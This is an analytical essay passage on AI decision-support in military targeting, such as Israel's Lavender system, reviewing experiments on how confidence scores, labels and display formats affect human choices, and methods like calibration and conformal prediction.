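Some clips had correct text labels, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. The labels were like those produced by Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and names objects on a screen. The researchers suspected that the footage in the first round had been too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the footage in the second.

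| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The paper presents these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but they average 77.6 and 69.4 per cent, the same rates it gives for all the clips together. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, since the margin of error for comparing two rows is roughly eight points for the clear footage and twelve for the blurred footage.

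The object the person held had a much larger effect. In the researchers' model of the clear cabin clips, when the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, participants made the right decision about 94 per cent of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the person held a camera. Participants therefore shot about two-thirds of the people with cameras. In the blurred footage they shot about 80 per cent. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape.

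They also conclude that participants hesitated to shoot, but they seem to have misread their own results. For the clear footage, they report that participants were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. Half the clips called for each, so the overall rate would have been about 83 per cent, not 77.6. The numbers fit if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were right. Participants would then have shot about 95 per cent of the armed people and 40 per cent of the unarmed ones.

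Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that participants gave the labels little weight because they trusted their own eyes. The briefing had also warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Distrusting the AI was sensible because wrong labels were as common as correct ones, so the result is not good evidence of algorithm aversion.

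Some participants thought the labels had influenced them. In the blurred round, they reported a positive effect for 37.7 per cent of the correct labels and a negative effect for 45.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. They also had a picture to look at besides the label, whereas an officer with only a name and a rating has no picture to check them against.

### Responsibility and distress

The Australian researchers discuss "moral buffering", the tendency to make decisions in ways that reduce guilt or shame. An officer who defers to software can spread the blame across the machine, the people who bought it and the commanders who ordered its use. The researchers did not test this, since they asked participants whether they had made the right decision and whether the labels had affected it, but not how responsible they felt. For future experiments, they propose raising the stakes to see whether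 people shift blame to the AI, and showing confidence values on the screen.

Confidence in a decision is a poor measure of responsibility for it. Most participants thought they had chosen correctly even when they had not. People may accept full responsibility for shooting if they feel sure the target was hostile, but may blame the adviser if they doubt it.

A sense of responsibility can also develop later. The officer who added about 1,200 people to a tracking system said it made sense to him at the time. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told Abraham. He might have answered very differently if asked on the day.

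Physical distance does not reliably prevent distress either. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, felt immense guilt and was a psychiatric patient by 1959, when the philosopher Günther Anders began writing to him. Renic and Schwarz also note that many accounts of drone warfare describe the strikes as intimate and psychologically straining. These accounts show that remote killing can cause lasting harm to the people who do it, but they don't show how often this happens.

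A drone crew may watch someone on a screen for days and then see the aftermath of the strike, which makes the victim feel closer to them. An officer who spends 20 seconds listening to a voice may be nearer to Gaza but learn much less about the person.

Distress is also different from restraint. An officer might approve strikes easily and suffer for years, or feel terrible beforehand and approve them anyway, as B. seems to have done with the battalion commander. Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines could spare soldiers this suffering. That would benefit the soldiers, but it could also remove a reason to object to a bad policy.

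### Numbers, screens and bureaucracy

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether common objections to autonomous weapons also apply to long-distance weapons that people guide. It is similarly useful to ask whether killing can feel distant without scores. In all the cases below, most of which come from Renic and Schwarz, officers could lose sight of their victims even without seeing a probability for each person.

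| Case | How people referred to or counted the victims | Probability shown for each person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second Boer War | A weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded | No |
| Vietnam War | A body count | No |
| American drone strikes | A "selector", such as a phone number | None reported |
| Lavender | Names that had passed a cut-off | None reported at the final check |

The body count in Vietnam differed from a confidence score because American commanders used it to measure success, which rewarded units for killing more people. An American medic called it "a real incentivizing of death". If a confidence score of 70 is calibrated, 30 in every 100 targets with that score are mistakes. That error rate could discourage a strike if officers took it seriously.

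The drone case has more to do with names than with confidence scores. An American intelligence source said that analysts eventually stopped using a target's real name, and that this dehumanised people before anyone asked whether killing them was legitimate. A phone number does not express any degree of certainty, and a code word could have had the same effect.

Most of the evidence for moral distance therefore concerns routine work, permission from superiors and ignorance about the victims. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the use of these systems came down to "human decisions". The error rate found in Lavender's sample check is the number most strongly linked to easier approval, because officers cited it as a reason not to check individuals. But they could have cited an error rate for the same reason if human analysts had compiled the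 list.

An experiment could isolate the effect of a score by giving officers the same file with either the label "militant" alone or the label and a rating. Researchers would tell half of each group that software had produced the assessment, and the other half that an analyst had. They would then ask how responsible the officers would feel if the target turned out to be a civilian. If scores create distance, officers who see a rating should feel less responsible even when it comes from an analyst. If they feel less responsible only when it comes from software, machine advice is the more likely cause. Adding a photograph and details of the target's family to some files would show whether knowing more about the person reverses the effect.

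## Experiments on how confidence is displayed

To find out how a score affects a decision, researchers have to change the score, or how it is displayed, and keep everything else the same. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested AI labels on Australian trainee officers but left this kind of comparison for a later experiment. Other researchers have made it, though mostly with students, doctors or online volunteers whose choices in the experiments could not kill anyone.

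### Percentages and words

American intelligence agencies usually describe uncertainty in words such as "likely". Critics of percentages worry that an exact figure makes a guess look scientific and officials too ready to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 people in two advanced American military education programmes. About six in ten were US lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents.

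Participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read the analysts' estimates in words and others as percentages, with "likely" given as 65 per cent and "very likely" as 80 per cent. The estimates came from human analysts, so the experiment tests the effect of numbers without machine advice. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

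The National War College officials and the public read all three proposals, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. The Air University officials read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue proposal.

| Group | Proposal | Change in support for acting when percentages replaced words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air University, 199 officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| National War College, 208 officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
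| National War College | Drone strike, all versions | −0.08 (not significant) |
| National War College | All proposals | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Public, 1,458 people | Drone strike, all versions | −0.35 |
| Public | All proposals | −0.45 |

Percentages did not make any of these groups more eager to act. At Air University, average support for waiting also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers made people more cautious. This is true of the public, but the only clear evidence for officials comes from one proposal, the neutral hostage rescue. Officials' support for the drone strike barely changed, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of about half a point.

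The words and percentages in the hostage proposal may also have meant different things to readers. The researchers translated "unlikely", which described the risk of hurting civilians, as 35 per cent. They later checked this against an earlier review of how people interpret such words, in which "unlikely" typically meant 16 per cent. People who read the percentages may therefore have seen about twice the risk to civilians that people who read the words imagined. The chance of finding and freeing the hostages was 52 per cent in numbers (0.65 × 0.80), but about 59 per cent if people read the words in the usual way. The questionnaire listed all seven phrases in order, which may have narrowed these differences. Even so, some of the extra caution was probably a sensible response to worse odds.

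A percentage on a targeting screen could have the same effect by showing uncertainty that the label "militant" leaves out. This would fit the earlier results on strangers near a target.

In a second experiment, officials from the National War College who answered in percentages were less accurate than those who chose from the seven phrases. The officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that 35 statements were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers scored each answer by the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so an estimate of 90 per cent for a false statement received a penalty of 0.81, and an estimate of 70 per cent received 0.49. The officials using percentages did 14 per cent worse than those using phrases, or 6 per cent worse when the researchers scored the phrases by their typical meanings.

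The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50, compared with 19 points for the phrases. Format made no significant difference among the more accurate half of the officials. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

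### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

In May 2011, American forces raided a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where intelligence officers suspected Osama bin Laden was living. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60 per cent and that other analysts put it at 40 per cent. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation".

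On the seven-phrase scale that Friedman and colleagues used, 60 per cent is "likely", 55 is an "even chance" and 40 is "unlikely". The two camps were only 20 points apart, but they would have seemed to contradict each other if they had used words. The percentages were also judgements rather than measurements, since people looking at largely the same circumstantial evidence arrived at different ones.

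Obama approved the bin Laden raid with 55 per cent confidence that bin Laden was there, far below the "near certainty" his 2013 policy required for counterterrorism strikes. The comparison is imperfect because troops can check who is in a building before they shoot, which is not possible with a bomb.

### Confidence shown for each recommendation

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) is the most detailed test of confidence that changes from case to case. In the experiment, 131 Australian undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain could change all three.

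Software called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. Sixty-seven participants also saw it described as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these phrases meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right, which was accurate. The other 64 saw no confidence information. Everyone learned after each mission whether they and the Recommender had been right.

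| | No confidence shown | Confidence shown, all missions | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations that were right | 75% | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Right recommendations accepted (hits) | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (correct rejections) | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Seconds for a correct decision | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
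| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The first two columns work out at about 84 correct choices in 100 without confidence information and 85 with it. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

The phrases still affected how participants made decisions. When the screen showed "somewhat confident", they took longer, found the task harder and were more willing to overrule the software than when it showed "highly confident". They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 36 per cent at the higher level, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

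The experiment also varied how much of the software's reasoning participants could see. In half the missions, bar charts showed how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's figures and which conditions it had considered, so a participant could notice that it had missed the rain. The charts helped more than the confidence phrases did. Hits rose from 86 to 91 per cent, and correct decisions came about a second faster. But participants rejected 73 per cent of wrong recommendations with the charts and 72 per cent without them, so nearly all the benefit came from accepting more good advice. The charts did not make the confidence phrases more useful.

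This is a mixed result for targeting, because an officer who gets better at accepting correct targets but no better at catching mistaken ones will approve more strikes overall and just as many mistaken ones.

### Willingness to accept and ability to judge

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, explains how people can respond to a confidence display without becoming more accurate. Suppose a person gets some impression of how good each recommendation is. Right recommendations tend to seem better than wrong ones, but the two overlap a lot. The person accepts every recommendation that seems better than some minimum.

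Two things then determine the results. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the minimum, and a negative value means that the person leans towards accepting. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* and the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, the false-alarm rate *F*:

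*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For "highly confident" recommendations, *H* is 91 per cent and *F* is 36 per cent, so *d′* is about 1.7 and *c* about −0.5. For "somewhat confident" ones, *d′* is about 1.8 and *c* about −0.2. The stronger phrase lowered the minimum for accepting a recommendation (*c*) but barely changed the ability to tell good advice from bad (*d′*).

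Moving the minimum is not a mistake in itself. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, a person should need less convincing than if it is right 60 per cent of the time. When every error is equally bad, the value of *c* that produces the most correct choices is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d′*,

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is right. At 60 per cent the best value is about −0.2, which is where participants were. At 90 per cent it is about −1.2, so they were much more careful than the phrase required. But even someone who used both phrases perfectly would have gained only one or two correct choices in every 100 missions over someone who made the best use of the overall 75 per cent, because people could already judge most missions for themselves.

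Some targeting errors are worse than others. If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, (1 − *p*) has to be multiplied by nine, and the best *c* at 90 per cent becomes zero. An officer with those values who sees a score of 90 should not lean towards approval. If the officer reacts as the students did and leans towards approval, the display has made the decision worse even though the score is accurate.

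### Pilots and soldiers

Some earlier experiments had better results. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested pilots with a decision aid for ice forming on an aircraft in flight. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots who saw a graph of the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

The aid's high-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time, but its low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some did, even when the advice was correct. This strategy would not have worked for the students, because the Recommender's less confident advice was still right more often than not.

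A confidence display may help an officer working from a target list even less. A cut-off removes the low scores before anyone reviews the names, so the remaining scores might all be between 80 and 100. A display helps most when it separates good advice from bad, but the cut-off has already removed most of the cases the display could have flagged as doubtful.

Research on soldiers began with the problem of friendly fire. Many NATO countries use combat identification systems in which one sensor sends a query and a second sensor, on a friendly soldier or vehicle, answers it. An answer is good evidence that the target is friendly, but the lack of one is harder to interpret because a friendly target's sensor may be broken, much as the British Tornado's transponder failed to answer the Patriot battery.

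Knowing the failure rate helps a soldier only if they also know what share of the people nearby are likely to be enemies. Suppose one friendly sensor in ten fails to respond. If half the people in the area are enemies, a target that doesn't respond has a 91 per cent chance of being an enemy. If only one in ten is an enemy, the chance is 53 per cent.

Canadian defence researchers studied a detector that marks possible targets for the shooter. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researcher Justin Hollands says that participants who knew about the detector's bias were "more likely to identify targets in accordance with" it. Participants also found targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. Hollands's description does not establish Motherboard's conclusion that soldiers shot better when they knew how far to trust the device.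 Following a detector's bias more closely is a change in willingness to accept its advice, as with the students, and it could make accuracy better or worse.

### Recent studies in medicine

Doctors are a closer comparison than students because they are experts making serious judgments. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right 81 per cent of the time. At first it gave only a diagnosis, and in later stages it also showed a percentage for each of the three possibilities.

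When the highest percentage was below 90, clinicians rated their trust in the AI 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, and their agreement with it 0.19 points lower, than when they saw no percentage. They also took about 50 per cent longer. Scores of 90 or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that they "substantially increased trust". Adding the percentages did not significantly change how mentally demanding or stressful the clinicians found the task.

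Low scores may not have caused all of the extra caution. They came from a real model, which tends to give difficult images lower scores, and clinicians would probably spend longer on those images anyway. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

The abstract also reports that high scores led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but the figures behind this claim look wrong. A drop of 1.5 percentage points at high scores is reported as significant, while a drop of 8.7 points at low scores is not, even though the study should have measured both about equally well. If the paper swapped the two significance levels, accuracy was significantly worse at low scores, as one would expect with harder images. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people are more cautious when scores are low, but poor evidence that high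 scores cause mistakes.

### Puzzles, logic questions and share prices

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Each group had 20 people, who each answered ten questions.

People solved 24.6 per cent of visual puzzles correctly on their own and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. Those who also saw a probability for each possible answer scored highest, but not significantly higher than the other groups that saw the AI's answer. They corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2 per cent for people who read an explanation written by a language model, but this difference could also be due to chance.

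The order changed on logic questions. People who saw probabilities got 47.0 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer and 72.5 per cent for those who read the language model's explanation. Both lower-scoring groups would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

People seem not to have used all the useful information in the AI's probabilities. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well above the next one, and the person's own answer otherwise. They did this afterwards from the same data, so the estimate may be optimistic.

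*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of a stated number. The researchers asked 121 people in Britain to predict whether companies' share prices would rise or fall. Participants made a forecast, saw the AI's forecast and then gave a final answer. The researchers randomly described the AI as either 51 or 80 per cent accurate.

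When their forecast disagreed with the AI's, participants switched to the AI's 27 per cent of the time if they saw the lower figure and 36 per cent if they saw the higher one. The figure had a larger effect on participants who were confident in their own forecast. Their switching rate rose from 16 to 30 per cent, compared with a rise from 40 to 45 per cent among less confident participants.

A displayed number can therefore change how far people follow a machine even when the machine is the same. But raising the stated accuracy by 29 points increased switching by only 9 points, and many people followed an adviser whose stated accuracy was barely better than a coin toss. The French aircrew described earlier also responded to reliability figures.

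### How targeting differs

The students in the vehicle study found out after every mission whether the software had been right, so they could learn how often a "highly confident" rating was correct. In many cases, officers who used Lavender never learned whether they had killed the right person. Without feedback, people have to take the score's accuracy on trust.

That would be dangerous with a system as overconfident as the experimental Air Force one described earlier. If officers accepted wrong advice at the students' rates, they would accept 27 of the 75 errors it makes in every 100 recommendations when it displayed "highly confident", and about 20 when it displayed "somewhat confident". This assumes that officers could check each case as easily as the students could. An officer who has only a name and a rating would probably do much worse.

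Displays might also help officers more than they helped the students. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded warnings improved performance in experiments where people had to do a second task at the same time. Their own participants had only one task and enough time to check the advice. A busy targeting cell is more like the two-task experiments, and a low score could help its officers choose which cases to examine closely. But officers with a quota to meet may not have time to act on the warning.

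### Percentages, frequencies, ranges, words and colours

Few studies compare formats directly. In experiments described by Tatasciore and colleagues, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid showed the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39:1, equivalent to 97.5 per cent. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

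| Format | Task | Accuracy | Time and workload, where measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | Choosing vehicles | 85 in 100 correct, against 84 without it | 11.1 seconds against 11.3; workload 4.3 against 4.4 |
| Percentage | Logic questions | 47.0%, against 48.5% without it | |
| Percentage | Breast ultrasound | Unclear | Slower with scores below 90; no significant change in mental demand or stress |
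| Rating, percentage or ratio | Coloured dots | No improvement | |
| Three-level warning | Monitoring alarms alongside another task | Better than a two-level warning | |

Probability words are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood lists based on evidence about how people use these words better than official lists, including those of the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. The students in the vehicle study avoided much of this problem because their training gave each phrase a percentage.

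Writing 80 per cent as a frequency, such as "8 of 10", may help officers remember that two of every ten people with that score are not militants. But if the system rates people from 1 to 10, an officer might mistake "8 of 10" for a rating of eight. None of the experiments described here tested frequencies, so both effects are guesses.

A range shows how uncertain an estimate is. If an officer must decide immediately whether to strike, a range of 70 to 90 per cent and one of 60 to 100 per cent may justify the same decision, because both are centred on 80. If the officer can wait, the wider range is a better reason to do so, because new information could change the estimate more. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that displayed AI confidence in various ways, including violin plots, which are shapes that are wider around likelier values. These displays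 did not consistently improve accuracy or lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately.

There is less evidence on colours than on any other format, although officers in Gaza reportedly used them for occupancy estimates. The three-level warnings, which resemble a three-colour display, worked better than two-level ones. But those experiments only compared categories with other categories, so they do not show that a colour works better than the percentage it represents.

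### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer could examine a case and reach a view before seeing the machine's answer. The West Point cadets and the participants in the share-price study worked this way. This order gives the officer a chance to notice something the software missed, and it lets researchers see exactly when advice changes someone's mind.

None of these experiments gave the same task to one group that answered before seeing the advice and another that saw the advice first. Cohen and colleagues came closest, testing both orders with visual puzzles but in separate studies. When 27 people answered first, their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer. In the other study, people who saw the AI's answer from the start were 29 to 36 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. People may make less use of advice once they have committed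 to an answer, but the second study used different people and a different selection of puzzles, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

Other results also suggest that people hold on to their first answers. In the staged puzzles, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. In the share-price study, people who read that the AI was 80 per cent accurate still kept their own forecast in almost two-thirds of disagreements.

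Holding on to a first answer protects people from the machine's wrong advice but also keeps them from using its correct advice. Ma and colleagues tried to help people judge their own accuracy better, for example by giving feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. People then rejected less of the AI's correct advice but followed just as much of its wrong advice. In targeting, following wrong advice is usually the more serious error.

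Answering before seeing the advice also takes time. The students in the vehicle study needed about 14 seconds for a correct decision when they practised without advice, and about 11 seconds when they saw the recommendation immediately. During practice they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time and rated their workload at 4.2 out of 10, so working alone was slower but not much less accurate or more tiring. Deciding alone and then considering the advice would probably have taken more than 14 seconds per mission. Those three or more extra seconds would add at least 50 minutes over 1,000 cases, which is small compared with the hours a proper review of real intelligence would take.

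It is harder in targeting than in a laboratory to have people judge a case before they learn the machine's recommendation, because an officer reviewing a list like Lavender's already knows that the software selected every name on it. Hiding the scores would therefore remove their influence but not that of the machine's recommendation.

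## Designing scores and cut-offs that leave the judgment to people

A wrong score will mislead officers however clearly the screen displays it. Most design proposals therefore start by comparing past scores with known outcomes and adjusting the scores to match.

### Correcting scores on known data

Suppose engineers have 1,000 old files and know whether the label "militant" was right for each one. They group the files by score and compare each score with the share of labels in that group that were right. The figures in this reliability table are invented.

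| Score shown | Files | Label right | Share right | Gap (points) | Score after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 112 | 56% | 4 | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 198 | 66% | 14 | 67% |
| 90% | 300 | 228 | 76% | 14 | 75% |
| 99% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 9 | 91% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of files in each group:

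(200 × 4 + 300 × 14 + 300 × 14 + 200 × 9) / 1,000 = 11 percentage points.

For high-risk uses, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest looking at the largest single gap instead, which is 14 points here. They found that modern networks were much more overconfident than those of a decade earlier. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training pushes its scores up because greater certainty still reduces its training penalty.

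The simplest correction is temperature scaling. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) explains, engineers divide the network's raw output by a constant, *T*, chosen to fit known outcomes. With two possible labels, a *T* of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 per cent (3 to 1). In the table, this reduces the calibration error from 11 points to about 1.

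Temperature scaling does not change a model's accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, and here it leaves the files in the same order. Before scaling, 500 files pass a cut-off of 90, and after scaling only 200 do. But a commander who wants the longer list back can lower the cut-off to 75 and get the same 500 people.

A score with a low calibration error can also be useless. If 3 per cent of a population are militants, software that gives everybody a score of 3 per cent has no calibration error but cannot distinguish militants from everyone else. Partly for this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on other measures, such as the squared gap between each score and the outcome.

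### Why corrected scores go wrong in war

Guo and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails, using models that classify satellite images. For one group of models, the calibration error on cloudy images was 40 points, and it was still 40.3 after temperature scaling fitted on clear images.

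*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on new subtypes of familiar categories. Software trained on some kinds of truck might similarly encounter others. On one dataset, rescaling the scores reduced their error to 1.4 points for familiar subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 points for new ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrected scores can be worse than uncorrected ones when the data differ severely from the training data.

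Inputs can also contain less information without looking unusual, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out. During a partial phone blackout, for example, targeting software might receive ordinary call records but far fewer of them, and its confidence scores would not necessarily fall.

Militants can also adapt to the scoring. If they learn that changing phones raises their scores, they may keep the same phone, while displaced civilians go on changing theirs. A feature that once helped to identify militants could then flag civilians instead.

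Engineers could keep refitting the scores if they knew the outcomes of recent strikes, but they often can't find out. Suppose an army strikes 100 people who scored 90 and later establishes the status of 40 of them, of whom 36 were militants. That is 90 per cent of the known cases, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 36 to 96 per cent, because nobody knows who the other 60 were. The 40 are also unlikely to be typical, since it is easier to confirm the status of a well-known commander than of an obscure young man.

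RUSI argues that deaths from particular strikes in Gaza are fairly easy to verify from journalists' reports, health ministry records and Israel's own surveillance. In 2024 it saw no sign that the Israeli military was trying to learn from its strikes. However, it is harder to confirm that someone was a militant than that they died. An army also needs information about people who score below the cut-off before lowering it, and strikes don't provide that.

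### When a calibrated score conflicts with an officer's own view

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that even a perfectly calibrated score may not let a person make the best decisions. They assume that people follow a sensible rule, under which someone who would act at a given score and a given level of their own confidence would also act if either were higher. In some cases, every policy that follows this rule is worse than the best possible one, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a good guide on average.

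In an invented example, an officer reviews 400 files and, before seeing each score, records whether she is doubtful or confident. Each cell of the table covers 100 files and gives the share of people in those files who are militants.

| | Score of 60 | Score of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer doubtful | 30% | 85% |
| Officer confident | 90% | 75% |

The score is calibrated, because 120 of the 200 people who scored 60 are militants, as are 160 of the 200 who scored 80. The officer's view is also informative, since 82.5 per cent of the people she is confident about are militants, compared with 57.5 per cent of those she doubts. But among the people who scored 80 and whom she is confident about, only 75 per cent are militants. This could happen if the officer and the software often rely on the same misleading evidence, such as a phone that its owner has given to his brother.

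Suppose the officer requires 80 per cent certainty. She should approve only the files in the 85 and 90 per cent cells, which contain 175 militants and 25 other people. But she would then have to reject the files on which she and the software most strongly agree, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. If she follows the sensible rule, the best she can do is approve everything except the 30 per cent cell. That adds 75 militants and 25 other people, so only 75 per cent of the extra files are militants, which is below her standard.

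Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned if this kind of reversal never happens. For any two levels of human confidence *h* ≤ *h′* and any two scores *b* ≤ *b′*, alignment requires

P(militant | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(militant | *h′*, *b′*).

Engineers can calibrate the score separately for each level of the officer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. After she recorded her view, the screen would show 30, 85, 90 or 75 instead of 60 or 80, and she could simply approve everything at 80 or above.

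Correcting scores for the officer's own confidence requires many cases with known outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used three levels of human confidence and eight ranges of scores, and ignored any combination with fewer than 30 cases. An army would need at least 720 cases to have 30 for each of the 24 combinations, and would have to collect new ones whenever conditions changed. The corrected score also includes the officer's opinion, so her unit could apply a cut-off to it and treat her opinion as just another input.

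Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in a follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, that with an aligned score, the best policy is a cut-off that depends on the person's own confidence. A doubtful officer might need a score of 95 where a confident one needs 80. Their method for learning these cut-offs assumes that people find out the truth after every decision, as doctors do when laboratory results arrive, so it cannot work for officers who never hear whom a strike killed.

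The experimental support is modest. The 2023 paper analysed the answers of 471 Americans on four tasks. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where the scores were almost perfectly aligned. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so the alignment may not explain the result.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran a better test. With help from a perfectly calibrated AI, 703 participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. Among people who first guessed the less likely colour, those with a better-aligned AI switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often. But the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also had different information. When they kept the visible cards the same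 and realigned the AI's scores, the gain was only about 2 percentage points.

### Sets of possible labels

Software can withhold a label when its confidence is low, or return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the right label a chosen percentage of the time.

Engineers start with labelled images that the model did not see in training. For each image, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1. If they have 99 images and will accept an error rate of 10 per cent, they take the 90th smallest result. If that result is 0.85, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent for each new image. For example, if the model gives "rocket launcher" 70 per cent, "water tanker" 20 and "crane" 10, the officer sees both "rocket launcher" and "water tanker" instead of only the most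 probable label.

If α is the accepted error rate, the guarantee is

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α.

Its main advantage is that it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. But it assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) says that real data streams usually violate this assumption, and that many methods for handling the shift without new labels work only if it is "easy".

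The guarantee is also an average over many cases, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Suppose 5 per cent of the vehicles in an area are water tankers. The sets could include the right label for 92 per cent of the other vehicles but only 52 per cent of the tankers, and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. For almost half of the tankers, the officer would see a set that did not include "water tanker". A set also does not show which of its labels is more likely.

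Trials with users have been fairly encouraging. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects, judging the emotion in a comment or classifying names. On all three, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people who always saw the model's top three labels. On the emotion task, they got 59.1 per cent right, against 55.4 per cent. The sets did not consistently save time. Where the model was bad at recognising a particular object, such as a battery, people using its sets tended to do worse than people working alone.

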